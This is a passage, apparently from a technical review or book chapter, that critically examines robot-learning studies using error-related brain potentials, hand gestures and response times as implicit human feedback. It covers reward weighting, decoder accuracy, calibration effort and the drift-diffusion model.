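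To limit the damage from wrong labels, the researchers multiplied the added reward by 3 exp(−n/80), where n is the number of episodes so far. This weight starts at 3 and falls to 1 after 88 episodes and 0.15 after 240. Training was faster and more stable with the fading weight than when they simply added the two rewards together. However, the simple sum gives the added reward a constant weight of 1, so some of the benefit may have come from the higher starting weight rather than the fading.

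With 20 games to watch, the method needed about 506 responses per person, equivalent to 13 minutes of watching and 76% fewer than the direct version needed. Xu and colleagues report that it made learning 2.25 times as fast as without human feedback. It also learned faster than the direct version, despite having fewer labels. The response count is direct evidence of saved effort, but it doesn't include the effort of fitting the electrode cap.

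People may not need to calibrate the decoder on each new task either. A decoder trained on a game about catching a falling egg gave a randomly chosen wrong move in the maze a higher error score than a randomly chosen correct one about 81% of the time. Training it on a simpler cursor game instead lowered that figure to 69%, so the choice of calibration task matters.

### Would buttons have done as well?

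Xu and colleagues also asked online workers to label the maze agent's moves with two keys, one for correct and one for wrong. They collected 281 responses across three speeds. At 1.5 seconds a move, they excluded the quarter of workers who labelled fewer than half the moves. The rest identified 74% of correct moves and 53% of wrong ones. In a later analysis of 12 people's maze recordings, the ErrP decoder identified an average of 70% of correct moves and 73% of wrong ones.

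The brain signal was better at catching errors and slightly worse at recognising correct moves. This comparison is rough, because the paid workers at home and the volunteers in the laboratory differed in more than how they gave feedback. At half a second per move, the workers caught only 22% of the errors, and their average comfort rating fell from 5.4 to 3.9 out of 7. Most said they would need 1.5 to 3 seconds per move, or longer, to label every one. Buttons might therefore be good enough for a slow robot, as long as someone is willing to press them.

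The decoder had a small but systematic bias. It recognised 77% of errors in which the agent moved to a wrong square, but 72% of those in which the agent wrongly stayed where it was. If the system penalises only the errors it detects, the agent is slightly less likely to be penalised for wrongly staying still than for moving to a wrong square.

### From error probability to dense reward

Those games allowed only a few moves at each step, but Kim and colleagues applied the idea to a simulated robot arm that moved continuously. The arm had to pick up a red can and place it at a marked spot without hitting a lemon, a cereal box, a bottle or some bread. The sparse task reward covered only success and collisions. The brain version added a reward of 1 − p, where p is the decoder's estimated probability of an ErrP. Since p can be anywhere between 0 and 1, the agent receives a graded signal throughout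 the movement instead of an occasional "wrong". A reward this frequent is called dense. For comparison, a third version had a hand-designed dense reward for staying close to an ideal path.

Each agent trained for 150 episodes of 1,000 steps. In the last third of training, agents with the sparse reward never completed the task. Those with the brain reward succeeded 39% of the time, and those with the hand-designed reward 54%. Kim and colleagues call the brain and hand-designed versions comparable. That is generous given the 15-point gap, although the standard deviations were about 40 points in both groups. The brain-reward agents' paths were also no more direct than those of the sparse-reward agents. The researchers attribute this to people's preference for paths that stay well clear of obstacles, but they measured neither the clearance nor anyone's preference.

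The simulation streamed existing brain recordings of 12 people to the decoder, so nobody was reacting to the simulated arm. For the reward to be informative, some rule must match recorded error responses to simulated mistakes, which requires a way to identify those mistakes in the first place. The paper doesn't explain this matching. If the rule relied on the ideal path, the brain reward was largely a noisy copy of the hand-designed one.

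The study is therefore better evidence that an algorithm can learn from a reward as noisy as a decoded ErrP than that a person's brain can teach a robot arm. It also can't show that the method saves effort. If each step needed its own two-second recording without overlap, one episode would take 33 minutes and a full training run 83 hours. A live system would have to reuse responses or learn a model of them, as Xu and colleagues did. Kim's (2025) master's thesis, *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control*, which Korea University approved in December, reports the same experiment and results, so it is not an independent replication.

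### Too much weight on the brain

A follow-up tested how much the brain reward should count. Kim, Shin and Jang (2025), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, used the same recordings with a simulated seven-jointed arm and centred the reward on zero:

total reward = task reward + α × (0.5 − p)

After centring, an uncertain decoder, with p near 0.5, adds almost nothing to the reward. If α is 0.3, a p of 0.9 lowers the reward by 0.12 and a p of 0.2 raises it by 0.09. Centring doesn't change the best policy when every episode has the same length, because it subtracts the same amount from every policy's total. It matters when success ends the episode early, because the uncentred term, 1 − p, is never negative and so rewards the agent for prolonging the episode. Even a centred reward can favour doing nothing. If success gave a reward of 1, an arm that hovered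 harmlessly at p = 0.2 would collect more than that in 12 steps.

The researchers trained agents for 250,000 steps at five weights:

| Weight α | Success rate | Mean collisions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (task reward only) | 0.22 | 2.54 |
| 0.1 | 0.33 | 2.98 |
| 0.2 | 0.30 | 3.74 |
| 0.3 | 0.37 | 2.41 |
| 0.4 | 0.26 | 3.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 1.86 |

At a weight of 0.5, agents had the fewest collisions but succeeded less often than with no brain signal. Kim, Shin and Jang suggest that a large weight amplifies the decoder's noise and rewards caution over progress. An arm that rarely attempts the task has few chances to hit anything. But collisions don't fall steadily as the weight rises, and the standard deviations (about 0.4 for success, and between 9 and 16 for collisions) are larger than most of the differences. The drop in success at 0.5 is consistent with the theory of biased rewards but doesn't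 prove that bias caused it.

The best weight also differed between studies. The earlier arm experiment tried weights of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7 and got the highest returns at 0.7. The two studies used different reward formulas and training lengths, and the earlier one judged weights by a return that included closeness to the ideal path. A designer with a new robot would probably have to search for the weight again, and testing each weight takes another training run.

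### What a fading weight discards

If too much weight on decoded reactions is harmful and the right amount is hard to find, it seems sensible to start with some weight and gradually reduce it to zero. Once it reaches zero, the task reward alone determines which policy is best, and any remaining bias from the decoder is temporary. But this also removes preferences that the task reward leaves out.

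Kim and colleagues motivate their arm experiment with one such preference. People tend to like a robot to keep its distance from nearby objects, even if this makes the path longer. The sparse task reward penalises collisions but not near misses, even a millimetre from the cereal box. An agent might learn from people's reactions to give the box more room, but as the weight on those reactions fades, it can drift back to the shorter path. Potential-based shaping has the same limitation. It guarantees that the best policy for the original task stays best, so the preference can affect how the agent learns but not which policy it should end up with.

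Whether the weight on reactions should fade depends on what the reactions are for. Knox and Stone define good behaviour by the task reward alone, and they write that the human model "provides guidance but not an objective". That suits a maze, where a frown hints at the way to the exit. For the arm, though, a frown may be the only record of what the person wants. Kim and colleagues therefore suggest the opposite schedule for future work, with a weight that is low at first and rises as learning progresses. The drawback is that the decoder would have the most weight when the robot makes few errors and false alarms make up the largest share of the decoder's alarms.

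In a later version of their system, Knox and Stone made the human weight depend on recent feedback instead of time. The weight rose in situations that resembled those the person had recently given feedback on, and decayed when the person stopped. A teacher could then step in late and still have influence, whereas DQN-TAMER's weight would be below 0.01 after 50,000 steps. Knox and Stone also describe another researcher's method, which gives the human model more weight when it agrees with the policy learned from the task reward. This guards against a bad decoder, but it also gives reactions the least influence where they carry a preference that the task reward lacks.

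None of these experiments could have detected whether a person's preference was lost in training. The researchers scored agents on task reward, success, collisions or a path they had fixed in advance, and did not ask anyone whether they liked how the trained robot moved.

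## A brain response stops the robot and a hand gesture corrects it

Designers can also use a decoded brain response only to interrupt the robot, not as part of its reward. A faulty decoder then wastes people's time but can't change the robot's objective. *Plug-and-Play Supervisory Control Using Muscle and Brain Signals* (DelPreto, Salazar-Gomez and colleagues, 2018) describes a system of this kind, built for a robot that chooses where to drill. When the decoder detects an error-related potential (ErrP), the robot pauses, and the person uses hand gestures to show it the right target.

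### The cue pauses, the gesture decides

The robot, a Baxter, holds an unplugged power drill in front of a mock aircraft fuselage with three targets. A light briefly shows the person which target is correct. The robot then picks one, with a 70% chance of being right, and starts to move its arm. A switch under the arm records when it lifts off the table, and the decoder analyses the brain signal from 0.2 to 0.8 seconds after that.

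If the decoder finds an ErrP, the robot stops and a light marks the target it had chosen. The person flexes the right wrist to move the light one target to the left, or extends it to move the light one target to the right. After 3.5 seconds without another gesture, the robot reaches for the lit target. If the decoder finds no ErrP, the robot keeps going, but a gesture at any point stops it and starts the same selection process.

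The brain response only stops the robot, so it never determines where the drill goes. A false alarm causes a pause, after which the robot can continue to the same target. If the system misses an error, the correction comes late, because the person has to see that the robot is still heading the wrong way and then gesture. The drill ends up in the wrong place only if the person doesn't gesture or the system misreads the gestures.

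An earlier system from the same researchers had no such safeguard. In *Correcting Robot Mistakes in Real Time Using EEG Signals*, Salazar-Gomez, DelPreto and colleagues had Baxter choose between two targets and switch to the other whenever the decoder detected an ErrP. With three targets, ruling one out still leaves two, so the robot needs another signal to choose between them.

Automatic switching also makes decoder errors more harmful. Suppose the robot chooses correctly 70 times in 100, and the decoder is right 54% of the time, whether the robot's choice was correct or wrong. The decoder leaves 38 of the 70 correct choices unchanged and switches 16 of the 30 wrong ones, so the robot reaches the right target 54 times, compared with 70 without the decoder.

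Salazar-Gomez and colleagues found one possible remedy. When the robot responded wrongly, by abandoning a correct target or keeping a wrong one, people often produced another ErrP that was much easier to detect than the original. A robot could use this signal to correct its choice, but the researchers analysed these responses only after the sessions.

### How a 54% decoder led to 97% success

Seven untrained people supervised the drilling robot for 1,054 trials. Its initial choice was correct in 69.5% of them, and after any pauses and gestures it reached the correct target in 97.3%. Yet the ErrP decoder's accuracy averaged only about 54%, while a decoder that never reported an error would have been right about 70% of the time. The 54% average is the lowest figure in Achanccaray, Clodic and Roy's 2026 review, *Error-related potentials detection to enhance human-robot collaboration*.

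The number of halts follows from the decoder's two error rates. DelPreto and colleagues describe its performance as fairly balanced between errors and correct choices, so 54% is a reasonable estimate for both. The false-alarm rate is then 46%. If the robot makes 30 errors in 100 trials, the expected number of halts is

30 × 0.54 + 70 × 0.46 ≈ 48

About 16 of those halts are for real errors and 32 are false alarms. A robot that stopped at random just as often would catch 14 or 15 of the 30 errors, so the decoder catches about two more than chance, and the system's success came almost entirely from the gestures.

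The experiment had no gesture-only condition, so it could not isolate what the brain signal contributed. The timing results suggest the signal may have slowed people down. Trials in which the decoder found an error and the person then gestured took 8.2 seconds longer than trials without intervention. Trials in which the decoder found nothing and the person interrupted the robot with a gesture took only 5.6 seconds longer. In those trials, the gesture that stopped the robot also made the first move towards the right target.

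Roughly estimating the total delay also requires the length of a false alarm, which DelPreto and colleagues don't report. If each one lasts 3.5 seconds, the same as the selection timer, 100 trials with both signals involve about 320 seconds of delay. Correcting all 30 errors by gesture alone would take about 170 seconds. The study didn't measure workload, so it provides no evidence that adding the brain signal saved effort, and the person also has to wear a cap with 48 electrodes.

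Speed is the better argument for the brain signal. The decoder has all its data 0.8 seconds after the arm starts to move. The researchers asked participants not to gesture before then, because muscle activity could contaminate the recording. The system then took about 1.1 seconds to recognise a gesture, so a gesture normally couldn't stop the robot until about 1.9 seconds into the movement. An accurate ErrP decoder could stop it roughly a second sooner, which might matter a great deal with a real drill. Part of that advantage is artificial, though, because people could gesture straight away if their brain activity weren't being recorded.

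### Why the gestures could carry the load

The gesture decoder uses two pairs of electrodes on the right forearm. Software filters the muscle signals, tracks how active each muscle is and passes the latest 1.2-second window to a small neural network 80 times a second. The network classifies each window as a left gesture, a right gesture or nothing. The system acts only if at least 60% of the last 12 outputs are gestures and at least 60% match in direction.

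The training data also taught the network to wait until a gesture was near the centre of the window. For each recorded gesture, the researchers added two copies shifted by up to a tenth of a second, still labelled as gestures, and two shifted by 0.4 to 0.5 seconds, labelled as no gesture. Waiting avoids the common mistake of classifying the hand's return to rest as a gesture in the opposite direction, but it adds to the delay.

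In a warm-up task that cued people when to gesture, the decoder gave a single correct answer in 92.8% of trials. During supervision, when people could gesture whenever they liked, it recognised 65.8% of left gestures and 85.2% of right ones. Most misses happened when people gestured in quick succession. The decoder classified 6 of 336 left gestures as right, and no right gestures as left. In about five hours of recording, it detected 17 gestures that nobody had made.

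For a control signal, missed gestures are better errors than false detections. When the system misses a gesture, the light doesn't move, and the person can repeat the gesture before the timer runs out. A false detection would send the drill to a target nobody had chosen.

Neither decoder was trained on data from the person using it, an approach that worked much better for gestures than for brain responses. In a longer version of the paper, DelPreto and colleagues (2020) compared ways of choosing whose gestures to train on. Networks trained on nine people averaged 91.2% accuracy on a tenth. Accuracy reached 94.4% when an algorithm grouped similar gestures and picked about four people who covered the main groups, so a few well-chosen people can be enough. The ErrP decoder was trained on only three recording sessions, and the robot's motors may have added electrical noise because people sat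 close to the robot.

The gestures could have provided better training data for the brain-signal decoder, but the system didn't use them this way. A gesture after an undetected error shows that the decoder missed the error in the preceding brain recording, and a halt without a gesture suggests a false alarm. Over a session of about 150 trials, these labels could have helped tune the decoder to the person, much as the gaze-typing system X2T learns from its user's backspaces. The researchers suggest using muscle signals in this way in future work.

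The robot didn't learn from the corrections either. Its choice and the target were both random in each trial, so there was nothing to learn. In a factory, a supervisor would have to correct such a robot every time it repeated a mistake. The benefit of not learning is that the decoder's mistakes can't build up in a policy.

### Teaching a robot what a gesture means

A robot can also use ErrPs to learn how to interpret gestures. In *Intrinsic interactive reinforcement learning* (2017), Kim, Kirchner and colleagues used brain responses to establish what a hand gesture meant, as Face valuing had done for faces with button presses. This Bremen team is not the Korean group that trained the simulated arm.

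A person made one of three gestures to send a robot arm left, right or forward. A hand-tracking sensor reduced each gesture to four numbers, three for the direction of the palm and one for how tightly the hand was closed. The robot had to learn which action went with which numbers, and the ErrP was its only source of reward. For each action, the algorithm calculated

score = predicted reward + uncertainty bonus

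and chose the action with the highest score. The bonus is large for actions the robot has rarely tried after similar gestures, which encourages it to explore, and it shrinks with experience. The robot takes only one action per gesture, so it doesn't need to estimate future rewards. Researchers call this kind of problem a contextual bandit.

The decoder examined two overlapping windows of brain activity after the robot began to move. The reward was 0 if either window contained an ErrP and 1 if neither did. Suppose the person makes a fist to send the arm forward, but the arm goes left. An ErrP would make the reward 0, which would lower the predicted reward for moving left in response to a fist.

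Requiring both windows to be clear catches more errors but also produces more false alarms. Kim and colleagues accept this because misses do more harm to learning. After a false alarm, a correct action goes unrewarded once and its predicted reward drops a little. After a miss, the robot receives a full reward for the wrong action and becomes more likely to repeat it, so it learns the wrong meaning. In the drilling system, a miss only delays the gesture.

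Seven people worked with a simulated robot and seven with a real one, including two who worked with both. The decoder's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on errors and on correct actions, was 91% in simulation and 90% on the real robot. The simulated robot chose the right action 89.4% of the time over 90 actions and made significantly fewer errors in the second half than in the first. The real robot chose the right action 91.9% of the time over 60 actions.

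These figures overstate how much the robot learned from brain responses alone. Before each test, the researchers gave the algorithm three examples of each type of gesture from another person, with perfect feedback, to avoid a long run of errors at the start. They report that learning was still stable without this preparation, but they tested this with only one person.

The evidence that misses did more harm is also thin. On the real robot, the more often the decoder caught the robot's errors from a person's brain responses, the fewer errors the robot made with that person (r = −0.90). But the robot made only 34 errors across all seven people. The decoder caught about half the errors for two of them, and the robot made 6 and 7 errors with those two, compared with 4 or 5 with each of the others. In simulation, the researchers found no such correlation, and the robot did worst when misses and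 false alarms were both common.

Calibration probably explains much of the gap between 90% here and 54% in the drilling study. Kim and colleagues trained a separate decoder for each person on 360 observed robot actions, 40 of them wrong. With the real robot, this took four sessions of 12 minutes each. People only watched the robot during calibration, but the decoder still worked well when they controlled it.

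Each person still had to watch the robot for 48 minutes to calibrate the system before a 12-minute test in which the robot made about five errors. They could have reported those errors by pressing a "wrong" button about five times. The brain signal could save effort only if the same calibration lasted through many more hours of teaching, or if the person couldn't press a button.

### Thirteen studies, all in laboratories

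Achanccaray and colleagues searched four databases in October 2025 for studies that used ErrPs in human-robot collaboration, excluding those that only built decoders. They found 13, all conducted in laboratories. They report detection accuracies of 54 to 87.2%, but this range omits the 90% and 91% from the Bremen experiments, even though the paper on those experiments is among the 13.

Other studies in the review also used the brain response as a trigger. A simulated smart wheelchair planned a new route when its approach to an obstacle evoked an ErrP, which the decoder recognised with 78.6% accuracy. Another study used recordings analysed afterwards to test whether ErrPs could trigger an emergency stop when an assembly robot crushed a part, dropped it or moved unexpectedly. The consequences of a false alarm depend on what the response triggers. An unnecessary emergency stop could halt a production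 line, whereas the drilling robot only waited a few seconds.

In most of the studies, the researchers programmed the robot to make mistakes in 20 to 35% of trials. This produces plenty of ErrPs in a short session, but a robot that unreliable would not be used in practice. The table shows how the number of halts changes if the robot errs only once in 100 actions. It uses estimated detection and false-alarm rates for the drilling decoder and reported ones for the Bremen decoder, which caught 87% of the real robot's errors and raised false alarms on 7% of its correct actions.

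| Decoder | Robot errors per 100 actions | Expected halts | Halts for real errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| DelPreto and colleagues | 30 | 48 | 16 |
| DelPreto and colleagues | 1 | 46 | 0.5 |
| Kim and colleagues (2017) | 30 | 31 | 26 |
| Kim and colleagues (2017) | 1 | 8 | 0.9 |

Most of the Bremen decoder's halts would be justified if errors were frequent, but about eight in nine would be false alarms if errors were rare. Even then, the robot would stop far less often than with the drilling decoder. The real figures might be somewhat better, because rarer errors tend to evoke larger brain responses.

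Mental workload and boredom may weaken a supervisor's error-related potentials (ErrPs). Achanccaray and colleagues had people move a robot arm while doing mental arithmetic. When the arithmetic was harder, their brains responded less strongly to the robot's unexpected stops. In another study, people searched a large virtual maze with a robot, and some grew bored in the second half, when their ErrPs also became smaller. Boredom is likely to be a bigger problem at work, where a reliable robot gives its supervisor little to do, than in a short experiment where the robot goes wrong every few trials.

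## Brain responses as weights on robot trajectories

The drilling robot stopped whenever its decoder reported an error-related potential (ErrP), so a false alarm also interrupted it. A robot can instead finish its movement and then use the decoder's output to set how much that movement counts in learning. *Customizing skills for assistive robotic manipulators* (Batzianoulis, Iwane and colleagues, 2021) describes such a system for a robot arm that moves around obstacles on a table.

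They had people with severe motor disabilities in mind. Steering a robot arm continuously with brain signals is slow, tiring and imprecise, so they left obstacle avoidance to the robot. But the robot has no information about how much room each person wants it to leave. One person may be happy for the arm to skim past a wine glass, while another would find that alarming.

In the first experiment, the person pushes a joystick left or right to start the robot arm and holds it there while the arm moves past a wine glass. If the path looks risky, they let go, and the arm immediately swerves away from the glass. Letting go is a correction, and the brain response that accompanies it is the implicit cue.

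### From one path to the next

Two numbers determine how the arm goes around the glass. One sets the safety margin, and the other sets how strongly the obstacle bends the path. The system looks for the pair that suits the person, in a loop:

1. While the arm moves, the decoder examines half-second windows of brain activity, 32 times a second, and estimates the probability P that the person produced an ErrP.
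2. The system gives the whole path a weight of 1 − P.
3. Inverse reinforcement learning finds a reward function that would make the paths so far sensible, and paths with higher weights count for more.
4. A search finds the two avoidance numbers whose path best fits that reward function.
5. The arm follows the new path, which then joins the data with its own weight.

Batzianoulis and colleagues don't explain how the many readings from one movement become a single P. The decoder counts an error as detected if its smoothed reading passes a threshold at any moment, so P is plausibly the peak reading.

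The reward function in step 3 uses three Gaussian kernels, which are bell-shaped curves of different widths centred on the glass. At any point on the table, the heights of the three curves indicate how far away the glass is. A Gaussian process, a flexible method of fitting curves to data, turns these heights into a reward. The result is a ring of high reward around the glass, which shifts and widens as new paths come in. To fit it, the algorithm maximises

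w₁L₁ + w₂L₂ + …

where L is the log-likelihood of a path, a measure of how well a candidate reward function explains it, and w is the path's weight. A path with a weight of 0.1 counts as a tenth of an observation.

The paper calls these paths demonstrations, but the robot generates them itself, while the person watches and can interrupt.

### What a low weight can and can't do

Suppose the arm passes 4 centimetres from the glass and the person dislikes it. The decoder gives a P of 0.9, so the path's weight is 0.1. The next path passes 12 centimetres away, which the person likes, but the decoder misclassifies the response and gives a P of 0.7. That path's weight is only 0.3, which is still three times the weight of the disliked path.

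A weighted average of the two distances is a simple stand-in for the full algorithm, and it shows the cost of different mistakes:

| Decoder's reading | Weight of disliked path (4 cm) | Weight of liked path (12 cm) | Average distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both correct | 0.1 | 0.9 | 11.2 cm |
| Liked path misread | 0.1 | 0.3 | 10.0 cm |
| Disliked path misread | 0.7 | 0.9 | 8.5 cm |
| No decoder, equal weights | 1 | 1 | 8.0 cm |

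The false alarm in the second row does little harm, because the liked path still has the larger weight. The miss in the third row removes most of the benefit of the decoder. Either mistake matters less when there are more paths. In one case from the study, the decoder gave three similar paths weights of 0.91, 0.81 and 0.35, and the low weight made little difference because the other two paths had almost the same shape.

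Researchers had used weights to deal with poor demonstrations before. *Imitation Learning from Imperfect Demonstration* (Wu, Charoenphakdee and colleagues, 2019) found that confidence scores on a small share of the demonstrations were enough to improve imitation significantly. Those scores described the quality of each demonstration, whereas the weight here is a decoder's estimate of a person's reaction to it.

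A weight between 0 and 1 can only reduce a path's influence, so even at 0.1 the disliked path pulls the estimate slightly towards the glass. Only the ratio between the weights matters, so three disliked paths weighted 0.1 each produce the same reward function as the same paths would if people liked them and each were weighted 0.9. The system therefore needs at least one decent path in the batch. With random avoidance settings, people released the joystick on about 27% of paths, so they would reject all three paths in a batch only about 2% of the time.

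Other methods use a bad path as an example of what to avoid. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) describes a form of inverse reinforcement learning that favours behaviour unlike the failed demonstrations. The centred reward that Kim, Shin and Jang used, 0.5 − p, would be −0.4 for the disliked path, which would clearly push the robot away from the glass. But it would be −0.2 for the liked path that the decoder misread, so the robot would learn to avoid something the person wanted. With soft weighting, the robot learns less from each correct detection but is misled less when the decoder is wrong, so the method suits a decoder that is wrong fairly often.

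### Fewer releases after 40 minutes of calibration

Thirteen able-bodied people aged 20 to 34 took part, eight in the wine-glass experiment and five in a harder one. The second group used the joystick to make the arm pick up objects and place them at four positions with obstacles in between. For each position, the system learned one path with an object in the gripper and one without, eight in total.

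Everyone first spent 40 minutes calibrating the decoder. They watched about 400 movements with random avoidance settings and released the joystick during about 110 of them. Their release rate showed no trend over the session, so there was no sign that they got used to close passes.

In live use, the decoder was 83% accurate when it examined the half-second after a release, or a fixed half-second of an uninterrupted movement. But without a joystick, there is no release to show which half-second to examine. When the decoder scanned the whole movement instead, its accuracy fell to 70%, and the weights came from this continuous version. If 70% is simply the share of classifications that were correct, this decoder, like the drilling robot's, did worse than one that never reported an error. Such a decoder would have scored 85% in the first experiment, where about 61 of every 72 test movements had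 no release.

The rate of corrections nevertheless dropped sharply with the learned settings. In the first experiment, people released the joystick on 60 of 224 movements (27%) with random settings and 9 of 336 (3%) with learned ones. In the second, the rate fell from 41 of 192 (21%) to 24 of 320 (7.5%). The paper attributes these counts to all eight participants in the first experiment and all five in the second, but the trial numbers in the protocol fit seven and four.

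The claim that fewer than five demonstrations are enough comes from the first experiment. Learning started from a batch of three or five random paths, and people corrected 2.2% of later movements after three and 2.5% after five. With so few corrections, the experiment could have detected only a large difference. The second experiment needed three paths for each of its eight conditions, or 24 in total. These path counts don't include the 400 calibration movements.

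Calibration also involved more releases than learning prevented during the experiment. Learned settings led to about 24 fewer releases per 100 movements than random ones. At that rate, it would take about 460 movements to offset the 110 releases during calibration, assuming the decoder kept working without recalibration and the alternative was a robot that always chose its settings at random.

Random settings are an easy baseline to beat, and averaging alone might account for much of the improvement. Suppose that comfort depends only on the distance from the glass, that random paths are spread evenly over the possible distances, and that the person rejects the closest 27%. A robot that ignored the brain signal and used the average distance of three random paths would land in the rejected zone only 9% of the time, or 4% with five paths. The real system did better than this in the first experiment,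 so the weights may well have helped, but the calculation is too crude to show by how much.

Counting releases also favours cautious robots. People let go when they feared a collision, not when the arm took a needlessly wide detour, so a robot that always stayed far from the glass would score well without learning anything about its user.

The evidence for personalisation is somewhat better. One participant's final paths passed closer to the glass than another's, and each person's paths were consistent across four separate rounds of learning. If the results had depended mainly on which random paths came first, the rounds should have differed more. But these two people are examples from eight participants, and Batzianoulis and colleagues acknowledge that the learned settings overlapped between people.

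They also compared the learned settings with those each person had accepted or corrected during calibration. The learned settings were significantly closer to the accepted ones than to the corrected ones. That is reassuring, but a plain average of random settings would probably pass the same test, since people had accepted nearly three-quarters of them.

### When the decoder was worse, people corrected more

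People whose brain responses were harder to decode put more effort into teaching, releasing the joystick more often while the robot was adapting. The correlation between decoding accuracy and releases was −0.66 for continuous decoding and −0.77 for time-locked decoding. Batzianoulis and colleagues explain that inaccurate decoding gave the paths the wrong weights, which led to worse new paths and therefore more corrections.

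Thirteen people are enough to suggest such a link but not to measure its strength. The approximate 95% confidence interval for the first correlation runs from −0.16 to −0.89, so the true relationship could be anything from weak to very strong. In *At what sample size do correlations stabilize?*, Schönbrodt and Perugini (2013) found in simulations that estimates of a typical correlation need close to 250 people to stabilize. *Influence of sample size and analytic approach on stability and interpretation* reports that, in brain-imaging data, correlations between brain activity and task accuracy shrank as samples grew.

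The two measurements are also connected because the researchers scored the decoder using the releases as the correct answers. Suppose a decoder recognises 85% of acceptable movements but only 50% of risky ones. Its overall accuracy would be 83% for someone who releases the joystick on 5% of movements and 76% for someone who releases it on 25%, even though it works equally well for both.

Inconsistent judgement could also produce the correlation. Someone who is unsure which paths are risky will release the joystick erratically. This gives the decoder poor training data, and the same person may keep releasing it often whatever the robot does. A better test would add random errors to the weights in only some rounds and check whether the same person makes more corrections in those rounds.

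Other evidence makes the causal explanation plausible. Achanccaray and colleagues report correlations of 0.87 to 0.97 between how well ErrPs were decoded and how well robots learned in later work on learning gestures from ErrPs. But in that work the brain response was the reward, so a poor decoder directly impaired learning. The arm that avoids the glass has a second source of stability, because similar paths can compensate for each other's bad weights.

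### The decoder learned from the releases

The decoder learned to recognise errors from brain responses in the half-second after each joystick release, so it learned to predict when this person would let go. Agreement between the two signals is therefore weaker evidence of a bad path than it would be if they were independent, and a system that added them up as separate evidence would partly count the same judgement twice.

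In the half-second after a release, the person makes a judgement, but their hand has also just moved and the arm swerves in front of them. A decoder could use brain activity related to the hand movement or the swerve instead of the judgement and still score well in calibration.

Batzianoulis and colleagues address the problem with the hand by pointing out that the main change over the front and middle of the scalp was in slow theta rhythms, between 4 and 8 hertz, which researchers associate with monitoring errors. Hand movements typically affect faster rhythms.

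They also ran a control experiment with seven people but excluded one because of a hardware fault. In one condition, participants used the joystick as before. In the other, they only watched while an experimenter held the joystick and never let go, even if the arm hit the glass. After each movement, they rated the path from 1 to 10, with 1 to 3 meaning that they would have released the joystick. The average brain responses to bad paths were similar in the two conditions, with a correlation of 0.87 between the waveforms and no significant difference at any moment.

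Nobody released the joystick in the second condition, so there was no hand movement and no swerve. The result is therefore good evidence that expecting a collision can produce this response by itself. It is less conclusive about how closely the responses match. With six people, a real difference could easily miss significance, and the researchers shifted the waveforms in time to align them before the comparison, which tends to increase the correlation. They had to align them somehow, because no release marked the moment when a watching person judged the path to be bad.

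The control experiment compared averages. The paper doesn't report how well a decoder trained on releases recognises single errors when the person has no joystick, which is the figure that matters most for the intended users.

The releases may also affect learning indirectly, by changing the robot's path. Batzianoulis and colleagues write that their learning method uses no input from the joystick, only the robot's paths and the decoder's output. One corrected path in the paper turns sharply away from the obstacle, but it still entered the learning with a weight of 0.84 because the decoder, whose output determines the weight, had missed the error. Since the weight applies to the whole path, the system can't separate the risky approach from the swerve that corrected it.

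### What the brain signal could add

The obvious alternative is to ignore the brain signal and give each path a weight of 0 if the person released the joystick and 1 if they didn't. In the example with the two distances, this would give 12 centimetres, exactly the distance the person liked. The study did not test this method, equal weights, or brain-derived weights shuffled between paths. Without these comparisons, it can't show that the brain signal improved the learned paths.

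For these participants, the releases probably contained most of the information the robot needed. By the end of calibration, each person had accepted or rejected about 400 combinations of the two avoidance numbers that the system was about to learn. A simple model could have estimated their preferred range from those records without the brain signal. Batzianoulis and colleagues have published their data, so other researchers could calculate which settings each method would have chosen, though not how people would have reacted to the resulting paths.

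The brain signal makes more sense for people who can't release a joystick, but all the participants were able-bodied and started every movement with the joystick. *Mind-controlled robots now one step closer*, an announcement from EPFL, the Swiss university where the researchers built the system, nevertheless says that patients can move the robot with their thoughts, without touch or voice control. Batzianoulis and colleagues suggest that an eye tracker could replace the joystick for choosing targets. The decoder would still need labelled examples, which these users would have to provide in some other way, perhaps with ratings like those in the control experiment.

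A brain response might also show how much someone dislikes a path, whereas a release is all or nothing. *Brain‐Computer Interface Training Fosters Perceptual Skills to Detect Errors* (Liu, Iwane and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for this. Thirty-two people tried to move a cursor in a straight line while the computer sometimes rotated its path by 3 to 12 degrees. The later, positive part of the ErrP grew with the size of the rotation. It was also much smaller when people didn't notice the error, averaging 0.43 microvolts for 6-degree rotations, compared with 1.46 when they did. The signal is therefore unlikely to reveal many problems the person has overlooked.

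These averages come from thousands of trials, but a decoder has to work from the response to a single movement. Its P also estimates how likely an ErrP is, not how strong the objection is. A mild objection with a clear brain response can produce a higher P than a strong objection in a noisy recording.

In the arm study, for example, a participant let five paths in a row pass without a correction, but the decoder gave them different weights, two of them below 0.4. Batzianoulis and colleagues take the differences as a sign that the person liked some of the paths more than others, and then describe the two low weights as probable false alarms. Either explanation could be true. The ratings from 1 to 10 in the control experiment could have helped show which is right, but the researchers used them only to divide the paths into good and bad.

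## Response time as a measure of how strongly a choice is meant

When someone chooses between two robot motions, the robot receives the same answer whether they strongly prefer one or barely prefer it. Their response time can help distinguish these cases, because people tend to decide quickly when one option is clearly better and slowly when the two are close.

Response time is a by-product of an explicit answer, not a social signal in the usual sense, so it can be measured only when a person is asked a question. It is still an implicit cue, because people don't normally answer fast or slowly in order to teach the robot. Like the brain responses that set the weights of a robot's paths, it changes how much another signal counts. Measuring it requires no camera or electrode cap, and researchers have worked out the mathematics of combining it with explicit feedback more fully than they have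 for faces or brain responses.

### The drift-diffusion model

Most of this mathematics is based on the drift-diffusion model, a standard account of quick decisions in psychology. The model represents a decision as a marker that starts halfway between two lines, one for each option. While the person thinks, the marker drifts towards the option they prefer, but random noise also pushes it back and forth. The person chooses an option when the marker reaches its line. If they value one option much more than the other, the drift is fast, and the marker soon reaches the line for that option almost every time. If they value the two almost equally, the drift is weak compared with the noise, so the marker takes longer to reach a line and more often reaches the one for the option they value less.

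The distance a from the start to either line represents caution. A cautious person needs more evidence before answering, which makes their answers slower but more consistent. Response time also includes the time the person spends taking in the options. The model treats this non-decision time as a fixed delay, and subtracting it from the response time leaves the decision time.

If v is the difference in value between the two options, the model predicts

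chance of choosing the better option = 1 / (1 + exp(−2av))

average decision time = (a / v) × tanh(av)

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. Now score each answer as +1 for one option and −1 for the other. The average score is tanh(av), so dividing it by the average decision time cancels the awkward part:

average choice / average decision time = v / a

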